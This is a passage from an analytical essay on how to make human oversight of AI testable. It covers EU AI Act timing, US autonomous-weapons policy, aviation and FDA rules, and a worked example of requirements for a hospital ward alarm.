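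Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for many high-risk systems. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one reason for the delay was to give companies the technical standards first. Those standards could still set limits that a tester can measure.

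### US weapons policy

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) covers weapons that select their own targets and weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. Both must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define this phrase. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that American diplomats called it deliberately vague in 2016, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the latest revision for keeping the ambiguity.

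The diplomats had a point, since a crew with one minute to stop a missile cannot deliberate as long as staff planning a strike for the next day. But the phrase doesn't specify anything a tester can measure. The directive itself requires officials to develop "concrete, testable requirements" for much of what it covers.

Its other provisions are easier to check. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for more input. The weapon's screens must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The services must certify that they have trained the operators. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this in an emergency.

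Some defensive weapons need no senior approval, including supervised systems that protect occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery that intercepts missiles in automatic mode would seem to be exempt. The ordinary rules on testing and training would still apply to it, so applying the lesson of 2003 would depend on how realistic those tests were.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No new version seems to have come out by early December. A Senate committee has approved a bill that would put the phrase about human judgement into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill does not explain what such judgement would look like, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up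 For Debate* points out. Draft text from Senator Coons's office (2026) would make the department sort its systems by the level of human judgement they need, which would at least force it to name a level for each one.

### European aviation and American clinical software

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by the role they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with a person as a team (Unmanned Airspace). At Level 3, which EASA calls "advanced automation", the person may be somewhere else or not present at all. In a September 2026 paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA still presented its rules on trustworthy AI as a proposal and listed them alongside a draft of its longer technical guidance (EASA, 2026).

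An inspector could probably work out a system's class from its design, but the class does not indicate how reliable the system is. Suppose two tools in the same class, Level 1, suggest airports for a diversion. One is right almost every time and the other only in clear weather. Pilots should follow the first far more often.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software the agency regulates as a medical device. Congress exempted some programs in 2016. One condition of the exemption is that the company must intend the software to let doctors review the basis for a recommendation, rather than rely primarily on the recommendation. A tester can check whether the screen gives reasons. But the condition concerns what the company intends, and a doctor who never reads the reasons relies on the software as heavily as if it gave none.

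The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the agency now reads the law more loosely and allows software to offer a single recommendation. Lawyers differ on what the revision means for urgent decisions. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* concludes that software for such decisions still counts as a device, whereas National Law Review finds that the FDA removed most of the language saying so and may have left the rest in by mistake.

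The ward alarm in the earlier example would probably not qualify for the exemption. Faegre Drinker (2026) advises that software generally stays under FDA oversight if it relies on continuous measurements or predicts what will happen soon.

### Why a precise rule is hard to write

Lawmakers have good reasons to avoid setting numerical limits. A machine can be excellent on sharp X-rays and poor on blurred ones, and an update can reverse that. A limit that suits senior pathologists may be wrong for trainees. People also disagree about how much worse a miss is than a needless check, and a national law would have to apply one answer to every ward.

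The override rate is the easiest number to check, but setting a target for it can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a hospital fears that its nurses follow the ward alarm without thinking, so it orders them to override at least a fifth of alarms. On the example ward, the alarm sounds for 45 deteriorating patients and 95 stable ones, and a miss counts ten times as much as a needless check. A nurse with no other evidence would have to dismiss 28 alarms at random, and about nine of those patients would be deteriorating.

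| What the nurse does | Alarms overridden | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every alarm | 0% | 145 units |
| Dismisses a fifth of alarms at random | 20% | 216 units |
| Dismisses an alarm if the patient is sitting up and chatting | 44% | 133 units |
| Dismisses the same number at random | 44% | About 300 units |

The last two nurses have the same override rate, but one does less than half as much harm. A quota in the opposite direction would also fail. If the hospital required nurses to follow at least 80 per cent of alarms, the nurse who watches for chatting patients would have to follow more than half of the alarms she had good reason to dismiss. On a ward where 200 patients in 1,000 were deteriorating, even a chatting patient would be at high enough risk to need a check, so the right override rate on that evidence would be zero.

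### Green's criticism of oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that make people oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued that the evidence shows people cannot do what these policies require. As a result, he argued, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. An agency that adopts one can answer its critics by pointing to the official who reviews each decision, which lets the agency and the supplier escape responsibility for the harm.

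Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the agency's justification and evidence. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint from a critic named Walter, that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

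The experiments on radiologists and fact-checkers support Green's first argument, since people with the final say often did worse than the machine alone. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County are a counterexample, because they corrected many faulty scores. His second argument is harder to test because it depends on what agencies would have done without an oversight rule. Some might have used the same algorithm without human oversight.

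The best defence of oversight rules is that they give people powers they would otherwise lack, such as the Allegheny workers' authority to disagree with the tool. A person at the scene can also stop a machine on the day it fails, long before a regulator acts. And lawmakers can require oversight without treating it as a substitute for a sound machine. Article 14 is one of several requirements for high-risk systems, and it is written particularly for risks that remain after suppliers have met the others.

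This defence justifies giving an operator the power to override the machine, but not counting her as a safeguard before anyone has tested whether she catches errors. Green's demand for evidence is compatible with Article 14, and a regulator could adopt it by asking each supplier and user for the results of such a test.

### Who takes the blame

Operators also respond to what will happen to them if they are wrong. In a 2021 experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended the standard treatment, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable if he followed the recommendation than if he rejected it. When the AI had recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting it gave him no similar protection. The cases were imagined, but real juries are also drawn from the public.

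Blame can make a nurse rely on an alarm too much even if she has no automation bias. Suppose a miss is really 10 times as bad as a needless check, but the hospital logs every alarm she dismisses, so she treats a miss after an alarm as 50 times as bad. Nobody would blame her for a miss when the alarm was silent, so she treats that as only twice as bad. She would then demand evidence five times as strong as she should, both before dismissing an alarm and before checking a patient when the alarm is silent.

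Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the June memorandum keeps commanders at every level personally accountable for its obligations on AI. But clear accountability does not by itself prevent mistakes. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

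Ramos thinks an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he opposes letting a machine make such decisions in ground combat. His account shows why people value an officer who answers for a decision. It also shows that someone can accept full responsibility and still lack the one piece of information that would have changed his mind. Speed makes this more likely, and critics at a Washington hearing warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

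Under a fairer rule, an operator is judged by the evidence and time she had, whatever happened afterwards. The hospital could promise not to discipline a nurse who followed its written procedure, even if she dismissed an alarm for a patient who later collapsed. The manager who set the procedure and the staffing would be responsible for them, and the supplier would be responsible if its alarm made more errors than promised.

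### A testable requirement for the ward alarm

Most of the work on a requirement belongs before the hospital chooses a product. The National Academies committee describes human-systems integration as running from the first idea for a system through its years of use, and starts with observing and interviewing the people who will use it. It cites an AI system for diabetic eye disease that matched specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons that emerged only there. Hospital staff should therefore watch how nurses on the ward handle alarms now, including at night, before they write anything like the following draft:

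1. The alarm is for adult wards where between 4.5 and 6 per cent of patients deteriorate. If a sensor stops working, the screen shows that patient as unmonitored.
2. Nurses check a patient whose risk of deterioration is above 9 per cent. In practice, they check after every alarm unless they see a sign on the hospital's list of reassuring signs, and they check without an alarm if they see one on its list of warning signs. The medical director sets the threshold and both lists.
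3. At normal night staffing, a nurse responds within five minutes to at least 95 per cent of alarms. If nobody responds in that time, the alarm calls a second nurse.
4. Before the alarm goes into use, 30 of the nurses who will work with it each judge 30 simulated patients while doing their usual tasks. The cases include false alarms and misses modelled on the alarm's own errors. The nurses' mistakes stay within the limits in the table below.
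5. The supplier announces every change to the software, settings or sensors in advance. The hospital first reruns the alarm on a fixed set of past cases. It repeats the nurses' test if the display has changed or if the alarm now makes different errors on any kind of patient, and it keeps the old version until the new one passes.

The range in the first clause is narrow because of the second clause. Suppose "sitting up and chatting" is on the reassuring list and "suddenly confused" is on the warning list, with the strengths given earlier. If more than about 6.3 per cent of patients deteriorate, a chatting patient whose alarm sounds is still above the threshold, and a nurse following the list would wrongly leave her. If fewer than about 4.3 per cent do, a confused patient without an alarm is below the threshold, and the nurse would check her needlessly. A ward whose rate falls outside this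 range needs different lists.

| Simulated patient | Nurse's mistake | Limit | Cases | Most mistakes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating, alarm sounds | Does not check | 5% | 200 | 4 |
| Stable, alarm sounds | Checks | 60% | 100 | 51 |
| Deteriorating, alarm silent | Does not check | 60% | 100 | 51 |
| Stable, alarm silent | Checks | 2% | 500 | 4 |

The test allows fewer mistakes than the limit implies, so that nurses are unlikely to pass by luck. If their true error rate in any row were at the limit, they would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing that row, provided the cases were independent. Actors or video could show the nurses the bedside evidence that the alarm lacks.

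To see whether the limits are good enough, the hospital can weight them by how common each kind of patient is. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the error rates in the four rows, from top to bottom, then on the example ward of 1,000 patients:

total harm = 450*a* + 95*b* + 50*c* + 855*d*

The first number is the 45 deteriorating patients with an alarm, multiplied by ten because each miss counts as ten units. A nurse who checks every patient with an alarm and no others has *b* and *c* equal to 1 and the other rates equal to 0, which gives the 145 units found earlier. If all four rates are at their limits, the total is about 127. The last limit has to be strict because so many stable patients have no alarm. If nurses needlessly checked 10 per cent of them instead of 2, the total would rise to 195.

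Unlike a quota, these limits favour nurses who can tell true alarms from false ones. A nurse who dismissed 40 per cent of alarms at random would meet the second limit but fail the first, because she would dismiss 40 per cent of the true alarms. If a pilot study shows that the nurses cannot do better than 145 units, the hospital should tell them to check the patient after every alarm and otherwise see patients only on their normal rounds.

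The figures in the draft are only examples. The National Academies committee lists how to express acceptable uncertainty in a requirement as an open research question, so there is no standard method for choosing them. But it does want user testing before each software update, especially one that changes what people see or how the system behaves, and a record in which staff report unexpected behaviour. It also stresses that training cannot replace proper design and testing.

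### What changes in a cockpit or for a weapon

Pilots should have almost no discretion over some cockpit recommendations. Under the rule adopted after Überlingen, the target for collision-avoidance advice should be near-total compliance. The test would measure how quickly and accurately pilots start the manoeuvre, and whether they give priority to a stall warning that sounds at the same time. Because pilots have no time to filter out false advice, the requirement would limit how much of it the machine may give.

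Tests of other cockpit automation need to include faulty sensors. *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) blames the 737 MAX crashes partly on the misplaced trust that Boeing and its regulator had in the software. It recommends introducing a new military system gradually, through training, before fully certifying it, and monitoring the operators as well as the machine.

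For a weapon, the commander has to set the action threshold for each mission. If she considers shooting down a friendly aircraft four times as bad as letting a missile through, her crew should fire only when the probability of a missile is above 80 per cent. An enemy can also learn what the machine recognises and change tactics, so a fixed set of past cases soon becomes a poor test. Directive 3000.09 therefore requires tests against opponents who adapt. Some planted cases should resemble the one Ramos faced, in which every source agreed but was wrong. Since judgement alone is unlikely to catch such an error, the requirement should add a separate step, such as confirming where friendly forces are before firing.

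The conditions of use matter even more for weapons than on a ward. The directive requires a new senior review if changes to a weapon's software, targets or surroundings take it outside what officials approved. A requirement for the Patriot could likewise permit its automatic mode under heavy missile attack but require new tests before anyone used that mode in airspace full of friendly aircraft.
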